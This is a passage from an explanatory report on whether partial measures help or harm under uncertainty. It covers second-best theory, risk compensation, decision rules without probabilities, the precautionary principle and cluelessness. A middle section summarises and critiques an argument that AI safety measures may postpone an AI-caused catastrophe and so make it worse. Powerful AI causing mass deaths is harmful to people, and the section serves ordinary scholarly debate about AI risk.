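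The real chance is much smaller. If sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food plants, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mostly by how much land and feed they can afford. He compares the shopper to a voter in an election where one candidate has a large, reliable lead.

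If he is right, people who go by expected value may have no reason to do things that matter greatly when everyone does them. Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move the thresholds further apart but don't remove them, and that crossing a more distant threshold will usually have a larger effect. Richard's customer knows both the sales record and the exact trigger, but a shopper who knows only that buffers exist has little idea how close the next threshold is.

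Hedden also thinks Budolfson looks at too short a period. A slight fall in profits may not change the size of this year's herd, but it could help persuade a rancher to leave the business later. And a purchase can be wrong even if its effect is smaller than average. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, a purchase that adds only 0.01 of a chicken on average does more harm than good.

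Hedden concedes that no argument can settle the matter without evidence about how the supply chain works, so Budolfson could be right about some goods and wrong about others. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) adds that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are often equally good reasons for the whole group not to. Richard would still print 20,000 shirts if 1,000 extra customers bought them, so together they would affect his production no more than each does alone.

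*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* offers another defense of contributing. It considers a voter in a safe state, where polls give one candidate well over a 99% chance of winning. Her vote will almost certainly change nothing, but people like her are facing the same decision, so her choice to vote is evidence that they will vote too. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had done them, so this evidence can be enough to make voting right. Causal decision theorists reply that she should consider only what her vote causes, and the dispute remains unsettled.

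The solution is simpler for the donor to the bridge, because the organisers can ask for pledges and collect the money only if the total covers the cost. She then loses nothing if too few others pledge.

### Removing one of two faults

A partial measure can also do harm if it completely removes a fault that was limiting the damage from another. Suppose a single company makes a product that pollutes a river. It can sell *Q* units at a price of 12 − *Q*. Each unit costs the company 2 to make and causes uncompensated harm of 4 to people downstream.

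The first unit is worth about 12 to its buyer and costs society 6, counting the pollution, for a gain of about 6. The gain falls steadily as the company sells to people who want the product less. Adding up the gains from *Q* units gives

Welfare = 6Q − Q²/2

Welfare is highest, at 18, when output is 6. The company ignores the pollution and maximises its profit, *Q*(10 − *Q*), by making 5 units. If many companies competed instead, they would drive the price down to 2 and make 10 units. The table compares these results with what happens if the government charges a pollution tax of 4 per unit and returns the money to the public.

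| Arrangement | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 5 | 17.5 |
| Competition, no tax | 10 | 10 |
| Monopoly, with tax | 3 | 13.5 |
| Competition, with tax | 6 | 18 |

Monopoly and untaxed pollution are both problems, but fixing only one makes things worse. A polluting monopolist limits output to keep its price up, which also reduces pollution. It already produces slightly too little, and a tax makes it cut output further. *Market Structure and Externalities*, a textbook chapter, confirms that a tax equal to the harm gives the best result under competition but not in other kinds of market.

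Removing both faults raises welfare by only half a unit, while removing only the monopoly lowers it by 7.5. If the government breaks up the monopoly first and can't reverse this, it needs to be about 94% sure that the tax will follow. If it can't break up the monopoly at all, the best policy is to subsidise the polluter by 2 per unit so that it makes 6 units, even though the principle that polluters should pay would suggest taxing it.

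An ideal economy satisfies a list of conditions, such as prices that equal the full cost of making each good. *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, proves that if something prevents an economy from satisfying one condition, satisfying the others is generally no longer best.

The right adjustment can go in any direction. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls the example of a country that makes one good and imports two others, with a fixed tax on one of the imports. The best tax on the other import may be higher than the fixed tax, lower than it, or below zero (a subsidy), depending on which goods people use together and which they substitute for one another.

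Piecemeal reform can still improve welfare, although people sometimes take the theorem to mean that it is hopeless. In the example of the polluting company, breaking up the monopoly would improve welfare even without a tax if each unit did less than 2.5 of harm instead of 4. Even with a harm of 4, a smaller reform would work. If the government allowed one competitor, and each company chose its output taking the other's as given, they would make about 6.7 units between them, and welfare would rise to about 17.8.

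Lipsey thinks economists should look for piecemeal improvements case by case. He objects to rules that are supposed to work everywhere. He gives the example of advising a poor country to abolish its sugar subsidies because subsidies distort markets. If subsidised American sugar then destroys the country's industry and its workers find no other jobs, the advice has done harm.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, as a general rule, officials who don't know which way to depart from an ideal condition should stick to it, because a departure in the wrong direction does more harm than one in the right direction does good. Lipsey (2012) replies in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* that this assumes the damage grows at an increasing rate as policy moves away from the ideal. In his example of import taxes, the damage grows faster at first and then more slowly, so Ng's rule fails when the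 fixed tax is high enough. Lipsey repeats that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context. This doesn't justify keeping the status quo, since the existing arrangement is also imperfect.

The theorem also assumes that the parts of the problem interact. If two parts of an economy don't affect each other, a government can fix one without worrying about the other, though Lipsey knows of few proven cases. Such independence may be more common outside economics. Wiens (*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, 2019) extends the theorem to moral and political principles. But Schwarz (*On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*) points out that the result concerns the ratios in which things trade off against each other, and assumes that the value of one depends on the amount of another.

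Schwarz thinks this is unlikely to hold for things that are good in themselves. If each contributes separately to how good a situation is, and more of each is always better, then the best attainable arrangement is still, in one sense, the closest to the ideal. A reformer who wants less pain and less injustice can therefore keep aiming for both. She needs to be more careful with means, such as competition or taxes, whose value depends on other conditions.

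### Protection that raises the stakes

Some measures make a failure less likely but more damaging. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 30% and doubles the damage a failure would do, from 10 to 20. The expected harm rises from 5 to 6, so people are worse off even before they pay for the measure. In general, if the chance falls from *p* to *q* and the damage rises from *D* to *E*, the measure lowers the expected harm only if

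q · E < p · D

In this example, the measure would help as long as the damage rose by less than two-thirds, to below about 16.7.

The flood town could face this problem if families who feel safe behind the levee build more houses there. At a 40% chance of flood, the levee remains better than doing nothing until the damage behind it reaches 62.5, just over double the engineers' figure of 30. Even then, the council should also count the new houses' value to the people who live in them.

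Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, use an extreme version of this problem to argue against work on making artificial intelligence safe. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Their argument runs as follows:

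1. The climber will certainly fall.
2. The higher we expect her to be when she first falls, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. We should expect her first fall to be from higher up if we give her chalk than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.
5. So we shouldn't give her chalk.

For AI, the fall stands for a safety failure, which the paper defines as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Height stands for how powerful the AI is when it first fails, and the chalk stands for any safety measure that postpones the failure. The premises about height concern only what we should expect, so they aren't refuted by the possibility that a high fall ends on a pillow or a low one on a spike.

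The argument applies only to safety measures that let the danger keep growing. Sterilising a scalpel or locking a door doesn't do that. Imperfect AI safety research would if, as Hunt claims, it encourages companies to develop more advanced AI.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and hope to prevent failure altogether. They need safety to improve faster than the danger grows, because merely making disasters rarer gives the AI more time to become powerful before one happens. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to improving safety that fast.

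Every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, such as the regulators who write the rules and the switches that cut the power. Near-perfect safety also requires precision that destruction doesn't. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, but almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if powerful AI helps with safety, the power to protect and the power to destroy could stay roughly level, with the lead changing between them. If both keep growing, a disaster would follow the first time the power to destroy is ahead, and it would be worse the later that happens.

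These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can reduce the chance of failure to zero, but the first premise is that failure is certain. A risk can last forever without making failure certain if it falls fast enough. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that no failure ever happens is about 81%. If it stays at even 0.1% a year, failure will come eventually. The dispute is therefore about whether the yearly risk can keep falling. The three obstacles make that harder but do not show that it is impossible.

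The second reply is mitigation, or limiting the damage when a failure happens. If there is a net under the climber, a higher fall needn't be worse. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same obstacles and may be harder than prevention. Cancelling the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond takes much more precision than throwing it, and deaths can't be reversed.

They add that mitigation can do harm by making the time of failure less predictable, even if it leaves the average time unchanged. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average is still year 10, but the expected damage rises to 125 units, because a failure does 25 units of damage in year 5 and 225 in year 15.

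They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing a drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread, unless it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. They also accept that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall. Their argument may therefore not apply to a safety measure that both postpones a failure and makes it milder, though its supporters would need to show that it does both.

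The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that looking only at the first failure leaves out too much. In one version, a serious failure would teach people more than a slight one. They answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it will make each later climb worse for the same reason. They admit they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks that one bad fall would end all climbing for good.

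In another version, the benefits of AI before the failure could outweigh the harm. The paper calls this a gamble, since a powerful AI could create a terrible virus as easily as it could cure cancer. But the point about benefits is hard to dismiss, because medicine is worthwhile even though everyone eventually dies. The extra years are good. If safety measures postponed a disaster by fifty years, the second premise would be true only if the greater damage from the later disaster outweighed what people gained in that time.

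The last version of holism uses the case of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, and then a city of 400,000. Nobody can save the town or the city, but someone can save the village. Saving the village is obviously right, even though the first attack will then be the much worse one on the town. Similarly, if AI will destroy humanity whatever anyone does, people should still prevent the smaller disasters that would come before.

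Cappelen and colleagues agree that minimising the first disaster would be a mistake in the terrorist's case. They doubt that AI is similar, because a very powerful AI might ignore people as people ignore ants, so the final disaster is not certain. An early disaster might also lead people to protect themselves better against later ones, and a good safety record might attract funding that brings the final disaster closer. They accept that the overall effect of AI safety measures is complicated.

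Their argument is strongest as a demand that people who work on safety explain how a measure avoids raising the stakes. It is weaker as a reason to do nothing, because a bystander who withholds chalk could still persuade the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. Someone who accepts every premise might conclude that safety measures should come with a limit on how powerful AI may become.

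### How other people respond

A measure can also fail because it changes what people do about the rest of the problem. Voters who see a modest policy in place may lose interest in a stronger one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, and theirs was to enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out.

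Offering people a nudge lowered their support for a carbon tax across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Hagmann and his colleagues suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. When participants were told how little the nudge would achieve, offering it no longer reduced support for the tax, and they still supported the nudge.

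Given this last result, supporters of a small measure can remedy the problem by being honest about its size. The result is also evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern and use it up on the first policy they see. But the experiments measured what people said they would support. A government that has adopted a nudge may find it easier or harder to pass a tax for many other reasons, such as lobbying or the price of fuel.

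However, Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in *Moderating Spillover* (2021) that focusing on people's own green behaviour rarely weakened their support for climate policy and could strengthen it. Both results can be true, since people may see a government programme as a substitute for a tax but not see cycling to work that way.

Suppose the nudge cuts emissions by 1 unit and the tax would cut them by 10. If the two don't otherwise affect each other, the nudge does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance of getting the tax by more than ten percentage points. How much a loss of support lowers that chance depends on how close the vote is. If the tax had no prospect of passing, losing supporters would make no difference, but in a close vote a small loss could decide the result.

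People can also respond to protection by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) makes the best-known claim of this kind. The United States began requiring safety devices in new cars in the 1960s, and engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman compared road deaths before and after the rules, allowing for other influences, and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths.

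He thought drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully. His figures over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. His comparison between states did not show the same pattern, which is a reason to be cautious about his explanation.

For risk compensation to cancel the entire benefit the engineers estimated, drivers would have to cause about 20% more accidents of the kind that kill people. That is possible, but we shouldn't assume it. Drivers still have strong reasons to avoid a crash, since even a protected driver can be seriously injured or lose a car or a licence.

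In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later tested whether seat belts make people drive more carelessly. They compared belt use and road deaths across American states that passed belt laws at different times. More belt use led to fewer deaths overall, and they found no significant evidence of more careless driving. However, belts saved fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had estimated.

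Their study shows that a safety measure can keep most of its benefit after drivers have had the chance to respond. It also suggests that officials should check engineering forecasts against what happens on the road. It doesn't directly refute Peltzman, because he examined different rules in an earlier period.

A safety measure can be unfair even when riskier driving cancels only part of its benefit. In an invented example, 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die in crashes each year. A new device halves the chance that a crash kills someone in the car, but drivers respond by going faster, which causes 20% more crashes of every kind. Deaths in cars fall to 60 and pedestrian deaths rise to 24. The device saves 36 lives overall, but four more pedestrians die because of the faster driving. Lower speed limits near pavements might keep most of the benefit without putting pedestrians at greater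 risk.

### Telling a harmful half-measure from a useful one

Nearly any measure *might* backfire in one of these ways, so a critic who names a mechanism still has to say how large its effect is likely to be. Five questions help with this:

1. If nobody ever adds to the measure, will it do any good? If not, how likely is it that somebody will finish the job?
2. Does the fault it removes hold some other fault in check?
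3. If the measure fails, how much worse will the failure be than it would have been otherwise?
4. Who will behave differently once the measure is in place, and who will bear the cost?
5. What would people have done instead, and was that any better?

People who complain that a small measure displaces a larger one can easily forget to ask whether the larger one is better. At a 40% chance of flood, the levee is better than moving, so the council loses nothing if building it ends talk of moving.

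At a 90% chance, the complaint has some basis. Moving is now the best option, with an expected loss of 39.5, compared with 42 for the levee and 90 for doing nothing. Suppose the town will never move if it builds the levee, but may move in time or do nothing if it doesn't. The levee is then worse than no levee only if the town would otherwise have had a more than 95% chance of moving.

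## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

So far, the case for the levee has depended on the probability of a flood. Suppose the river records are too short for the engineers to justify any estimate of it. The council still knows what the town would lose under each option, with and without a flood, and some decision rules need only those losses.

### Worst cases and regrets

One such rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Another, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same state of the world. If the flood comes, the town loses 100 by doing nothing and 40 by moving, which is the least it could lose, so the regret of doing nothing is 60.

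| Option | Worst loss | Regret without a flood | Regret with a flood | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Build the levee | 45 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Move most households | 40 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

A council that follows maximin will move the households, and one that follows minimax regret will build the levee. A council that maximises expected value would need only a rough probability, because the levee has the highest expected value at any probability between about 21% and 80%.

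To use maximin, the council only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. The rule's best-known defect is that it ignores everything except the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with another that yields either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin chooses the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Similarly, the council would choose an option that costs 20 more than the levee in a dry future and 5 less in a flood, however unlikely the flood was.

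The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions drawn from Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable results, and the threats are realistic. The town might meet these conditions if a loss of 45 would bankrupt it and a loss of 40 would not. Otherwise, the council has reason to care about the 20 units it could save by building the levee instead of moving.

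Minimax regret requires the council to measure how much better one outcome is than another, but it takes account of missed benefits. Hansson gives the example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Officials can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water, or do nothing. Scientists disagree about whether the iron would save the lake, whether the lake will recover anyway, and whether it will die whatever anyone does. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

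| Option | Only iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, Hansson's rule, the officials do nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under minimax regret, they add the iron, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Maximin therefore rules out the only action that might make a difference at the lake, though it led to the most drastic measure in the flood town. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to what people lose by holding back.

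The standard objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose an insurer offers the town a policy that costs 50 and pays 145 after a flood. If the council bought it and did nothing else, the town would lose 50 without a flood and 5 with one. The smallest possible loss in a flood is now 5, so the levee's largest regret rises from 15 to 40, while the largest regret of moving the households stays at 35. The policy's largest regret is 50, so the council would turn it down. But the council would now move the households instead of building the levee, even though neither of those options has changed.

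The council could instead make its best guess at the probability and use expected value anyway, as the philosopher John Broome advises for climate policy. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that a policy that is best on someone's guess may be disastrous on other estimates that fit the evidence equally well. If the council guesses 15%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 15, which is 4.5 less than the levee's 19.5. But if it should have guessed 90%, doing nothing has an expected loss of 90, which is 48 more than the levee's 42.

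### Working with partial knowledge

Governments often have precise figures, but the precision may come from assumptions that nobody can support. The economist Charles Manski calls this "incredible certitude". In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) blames it partly on incentives, since other scientists reward strong new findings and the public rewards simple answers.

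Research on capital punishment illustrates the problem. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) describe three assumptions that researchers use to estimate what would have happened without a policy. In an invented example, a state introduces capital punishment and its murder rate falls from 9 per 100,000 people to 8. In a neighbouring state without capital punishment, the rate falls from 10 to 7.

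| Assumption about the state without capital punishment | Its murder rate would have been | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate would have stayed the same | 9 | 1 fewer |
| Its rate would have matched its neighbour's | 7 | 1 more |
| Its rate would have fallen as much as its neighbour's | 6 | 2 more |

A researcher who makes any one of these assumptions can report an exact figure. Someone who is confident that one of them is right, but can't tell which, can say only that the effect is between 1 fewer murder and 2 more. Manski's field, partial identification, is the study of what range of answers the data and the more credible assumptions allow. A range is enough to choose by minimax regret, and sometimes by expected value, though many researchers dislike reporting one.

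Manski also discusses governments choosing between moderate and aggressive cuts in greenhouse gases. Moderate cuts cost less but allow more warming, so the better choice depends on how much damage the warming would do. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert used regret to compare three climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. Robalino and Lempert did not know the exact values of many quantities in their model, such as how much energy costs slow economic growth, so they picked 1,611 combinations of plausible values, then varied the five most important quantities across them to see how far each policy fell short of the best one.

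They also worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combined policy was preferable when severe damage from climate change was at least moderately likely, and so was an economy in which, for example, people learn about a new technology by adopting it. A government that accepted both points could choose the combined policy without settling on exact probabilities, just as the council can choose the levee at any probability in a wide range.

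All of these methods depend on which states of the world people consider. If the council leaves out a flood high enough to reach the new houses too, that flood won't affect the choice under any rule. If it includes every disaster anyone can imagine, maximin will make it plan for the worst of them. Dominitz and Manski suggest giving each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs in the table. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to 1.

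Suppose the council gives the dry future a weight of 1 and multiplies each regret in a flood by the flood's weight. The levee's largest regret is still 15, and the largest regret from doing nothing is 60 times the flood's weight. Under weighted minimax regret, the council should build the levee if that weight is above a quarter and do nothing if it is below. Dominitz and Manski find that weighting works less well with maximin. One fault is that giving a state more weight can lead people to reject the option that would be best in that state.

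The council may find these weights as hard to defend as probabilities. But it would only have to decide whether the flood's weight is above a quarter, and it could stop treating each possible disaster as either fully relevant or irrelevant.

### The precautionary principle

International agreements often deal with uncertain threats through the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, it bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It does not specify which measures they should take.

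Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, distinguish three kinds of precautionary principle. In strong versions, the mere possibility of severe damage is enough to require precautionary measures, whatever their downsides. In moderate versions, that possibility is a reason for measures, but other reasons can outweigh it. In weak versions, the only claim is that uncertainty does not rule measures out.

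The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting. It requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. But regulation creates possible risks too. In the flood town, doing nothing risks a flood, the levee might collapse, and moving might harm the health of elderly residents. A council that followed the strong version would have to reject every option in its table, just as it would if it rejected every measure that leaves part of the problem in place.

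People who try to play safe can exchange one danger for another. Friedman, in *It's a no brainer. Just play safe*, gives the example of the old advice to eat margarine instead of butter to protect the heart. Much of that margarine consisted of trans fats, which a later review of studies linked to a 34% higher death rate. Friedman suggests the advice may have killed several million people. That estimate assumes the trans fats caused all the difference in death rates, which studies of people's diets can't easily show.

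Sunstein thought that weak versions avoid the paradox but are trivial, because everyone already accepts that people may act without absolute proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people have often argued against regulation because nobody had conclusively proved a link between an activity and a harm. Manski describes a similar habit in medicine. Researchers test the hypothesis that a new treatment and the existing one have the same average effect, and they recommend keeping the existing one if they can't reject it. A small trial can easily miss a real benefit, so patients may go without a better treatment only because the evidence is uncertain.

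The philosopher Daniel Steel developed a version of the principle in 2014 that he intended to be neither paralysing nor trivial. It has a general rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. To apply it, people have to specify what harm they want to prevent, how much evidence of the threat they require, and what precaution they recommend. They must also meet two conditions of proportionality:

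1. Consistency: the same version of the principle must not also recommend against the precaution.
2. Efficiency: among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the least costly.

Suppose the council's target is to keep the town from ever losing more than 50. If the mere possibility of missing the target is enough evidence, the council must take precautions against the flood but must also reject the levee, since somebody can imagine it collapsing. That version fails the consistency test. The council could instead require a credible scientific account of how the harm would happen. If the engineers can give one for the flood but not for a collapse, the council can consistently recommend the levee. Moving would also meet the target, but it costs 35 and the levee costs 15.

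This answers Sunstein's paradox when there is better evidence for one danger than for the other. If the engineers have equally good evidence that the levee would collapse, no standard of evidence will favour the levee, and the council has to look for another precaution or compare the sizes of the risks. The decision also depends heavily on the target. If the town must never lose more than 42, the levee doesn't meet the target and the council should move the households.

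Another way to avoid paralysis is to keep the precautionary principle for the worst threats. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) would use it only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, as with human extinction. They call this "ruin" and argue that small risks of it add up. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 50,000 times has less than a 1% chance of surviving. They also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can justify any real chance of it.

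The argument about repeated risks is sound as long as the risk stays the same each time. Treating ruin as infinitely bad brings back Sunstein's paradox, because if both acting and not acting carry some chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected loss. Taleb and his colleagues partly answer this by arguing that life on Earth has survived billions of years of natural variation, so the risk from leaving nature alone is practically zero. Their answer doesn't help when people have already created the danger and doing nothing lets it continue.

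Sunstein has since softened his view. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar note that by 2021 he accepted some role for a precautionary principle.

### When nobody can foresee the long run

To use Steel's principle or any of the other rules, people must be able to say what their options might lead to. Some philosophers doubt that they can once distant effects count, such as the levee's influence on which children are born. In 2000, James Lenman argued that such effects can reach many people over a long time, rather than fading like ripples in a pond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when so much is at stake, even a slight error in a probability can change which option has the higher expected value.

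Hilary Greaves (2016) replied that some of this uncertainty is harmless. Picking up a pen with the left hand instead of the right might indirectly cause more typhoons over the next thousand years, but it might just as easily cause fewer, so the possibility gives no reason to use either hand. She calls this "simple" cluelessness. Lenman doubts that a lack of evidence either way justifies treating the two chances as equal.

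Greaves agrees that people face a problem when they have evidence on both sides and don't know how to weigh it, which she calls "complex" cluelessness. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a donor choosing between a charity that prevents malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. But saving lives may increase the population, which could speed up economic progress or use up natural resources. If resources run out, the future is worth −100; otherwise it is worth 50.

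Suppose the chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, and somewhere between 30% and 80% if she prevents malaria. The wish then has an expected value of 6. The malaria gift has an expected value between 15 and −60, and it is worse than the wish if its chance of exhausting resources is above 36%. The donor has no good reason to prefer any figure in the range, so she can't say which gift is better, though one child's life is obviously worth more than another's wish.

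This kind of uncertainty counts against doing nothing as much as it counts against acting. If the donor keeps her money, that too affects the size of the population and the use of resources. If the council does nothing, the flood and its aftermath will also change where people live and which children they have. Nobody can predict the long-run effects of doing nothing either. A critic who opposes the levee because nobody knows its effects in a thousand years has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to leaving the river alone.

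The result is still troubling for people who want to do good. On one common view, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every reasonable estimate. If the estimates never agree on which option is better, every option is permissible, including letting the child die. Anthony DiGiovanni has recently defended a broad version of this worry. According to *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the notice for an essay contest that invited replies to him, he thinks our evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions better serve everyone's good.

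Kollin and colleagues propose that people set aside, or "bracket", the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. The donor would ignore the distant future and choose the malaria charity, because 10 is more than 1. In "bottom-up" bracketing, she sets aside each person for whom she can't tell which option is better. In "top-down" bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of people for whom she *can* tell. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version, because the bottom-up one can favor an option that turns out worse in every state of the world.

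Both versions can make people's preferences circular. Suppose a donor has three options, and she knows only that the long-run value of one of them, A, is between 0 and 10.

| Option | Value now | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | somewhere from 0 to 10 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 more than A's, whatever that is |

She can't tell whether A or B is better in the long run, so she compares only their effects now and prefers A. For the same reason, she prefers B to C. But she knows C is better than A by 3 in the long run and worse by only 2 now, so she prefers C to A. If she would pay a little for each swap to an option she prefers, someone could charge her to swap from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving her with the option she started with and less money.

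Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can avoid such losses if people apply it suitably to whole sequences of choices. The proposal remains controversial. In the essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, Impartial Partially (2026) notes that DiGiovanni was sympathetic to this kind of reply but had doubts.

### Good enough in the widest range of cases

Analysts who work on deep uncertainty often recommend a different rule, robust satisficing. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes it as deciding what result would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

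The council could apply the rule to probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose its evidence is consistent with any probability of flood from 0 to 100%. The table shows the share of that range in which each option's expected loss is acceptable, under two views of what is acceptable.

| Option | Acceptable loss: up to 38 | Acceptable loss: up to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 38% of the range | 40% of the range |
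| Build the levee | 77% | 83% |
| Move most households | 60% | 100% |

The council should build the levee if it accepts an expected loss of up to 38, and move the households if it accepts up to 40. Because the choice can depend on this limit, the council needs a reason for the limit it sets, such as how much the town could borrow.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise the worry that the rule relies on hidden probabilities. To say that the levee is acceptable over 77% of the range, the council has to measure the range, and here it has counted every possible chance of a flood equally. If that means the chances are equally likely to be correct, they average 50%, and the council could just use expected value, even though it was supposed to have no probability it could defend.

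They suggest replying that perhaps none of the figures in the range is correct, and the council's evidence supports only the range as a whole. Measuring the range would then not mean assigning each figure a probability of being correct. They are unsure how convincing this reply is, and they think it fails when analysts count possible futures instead of probabilities, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

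Mogensen and Thorstad use a voting analogy to explain why the council should look for an acceptable option instead of the one that is *best* over the widest range of probabilities. If each possible probability votes only for its favourite option, the levee wins with about 59% of the range, against 21% for doing nothing and 20% for moving. But if the engineers submit three nearly identical levee designs, each slightly better than the others over a third of the levee's share, each design gets less than 20% and doing nothing wins. If each voter can approve every option that is good enough, similar designs don't take votes from one another.

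This works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. Many analysts count an option as good enough if its regret is low, but adding another option can change the regrets, as the insurance policy did. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute limit, especially for disasters. If the Earth became too hot for life and nobody could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, but it would still be a catastrophe. They admit that other voting methods might do better still and would not need a limit.

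Whatever rule the council uses, it can benefit from considering many possible futures. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, points out that analysts who test flood walls this way may discover better arrangements that nobody had considered.

Robust satisficing is less helpful with cluelessness about the distant future. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the methods are recent and their long-run results are not yet known, so there is little evidence that they lead to good long-run decisions. The recommendation can also depend on what counts as good enough, as the donor's choice shows. If she sets the threshold at an expected value of 5, the wish is acceptable on every estimate and the malaria gift on only 13% of the range, so she should grant the wish. If she sets it at 10, the wish is never acceptable and the malaria gift is acceptable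 on 7% of the range, so she should prevent malaria.

The council can at least base its limit on how large a loss the town could bear. The donor's totals include the whole future of humanity, and it is hard to see why 5 or 10 would be the right standard for them. She could apply the rule only to the effects she can foresee, but she would then be bracketing the rest and would have to answer the objections to that.

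## Doing nothing as a choice

The donor who can't choose between the malaria charity and the wish could also keep her money. So far, this report has treated inaction as one more option, and sometimes the best one, as it was for the rescuers of the ten miners. But many people give inaction a special moral standing, and blame someone who lets a child die much less than someone who kills one. If they are right, partial measures are at a disadvantage, because people who act may cause harm, while people who do nothing usually only allow it.

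### The duty to help when help may fail

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will ruin his clothes.

Singer's walker can be sure of saving the child. Suppose instead that she has been under water for several minutes and he has only a 10% chance of reviving her. It would still be wrong for him to walk on to save his clothes. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, proposes a rule that explains why. If a fact would give someone a reason of weight *W* when it is certain, then a probability *p* of that fact gives a reason of weight *p* × *W*.

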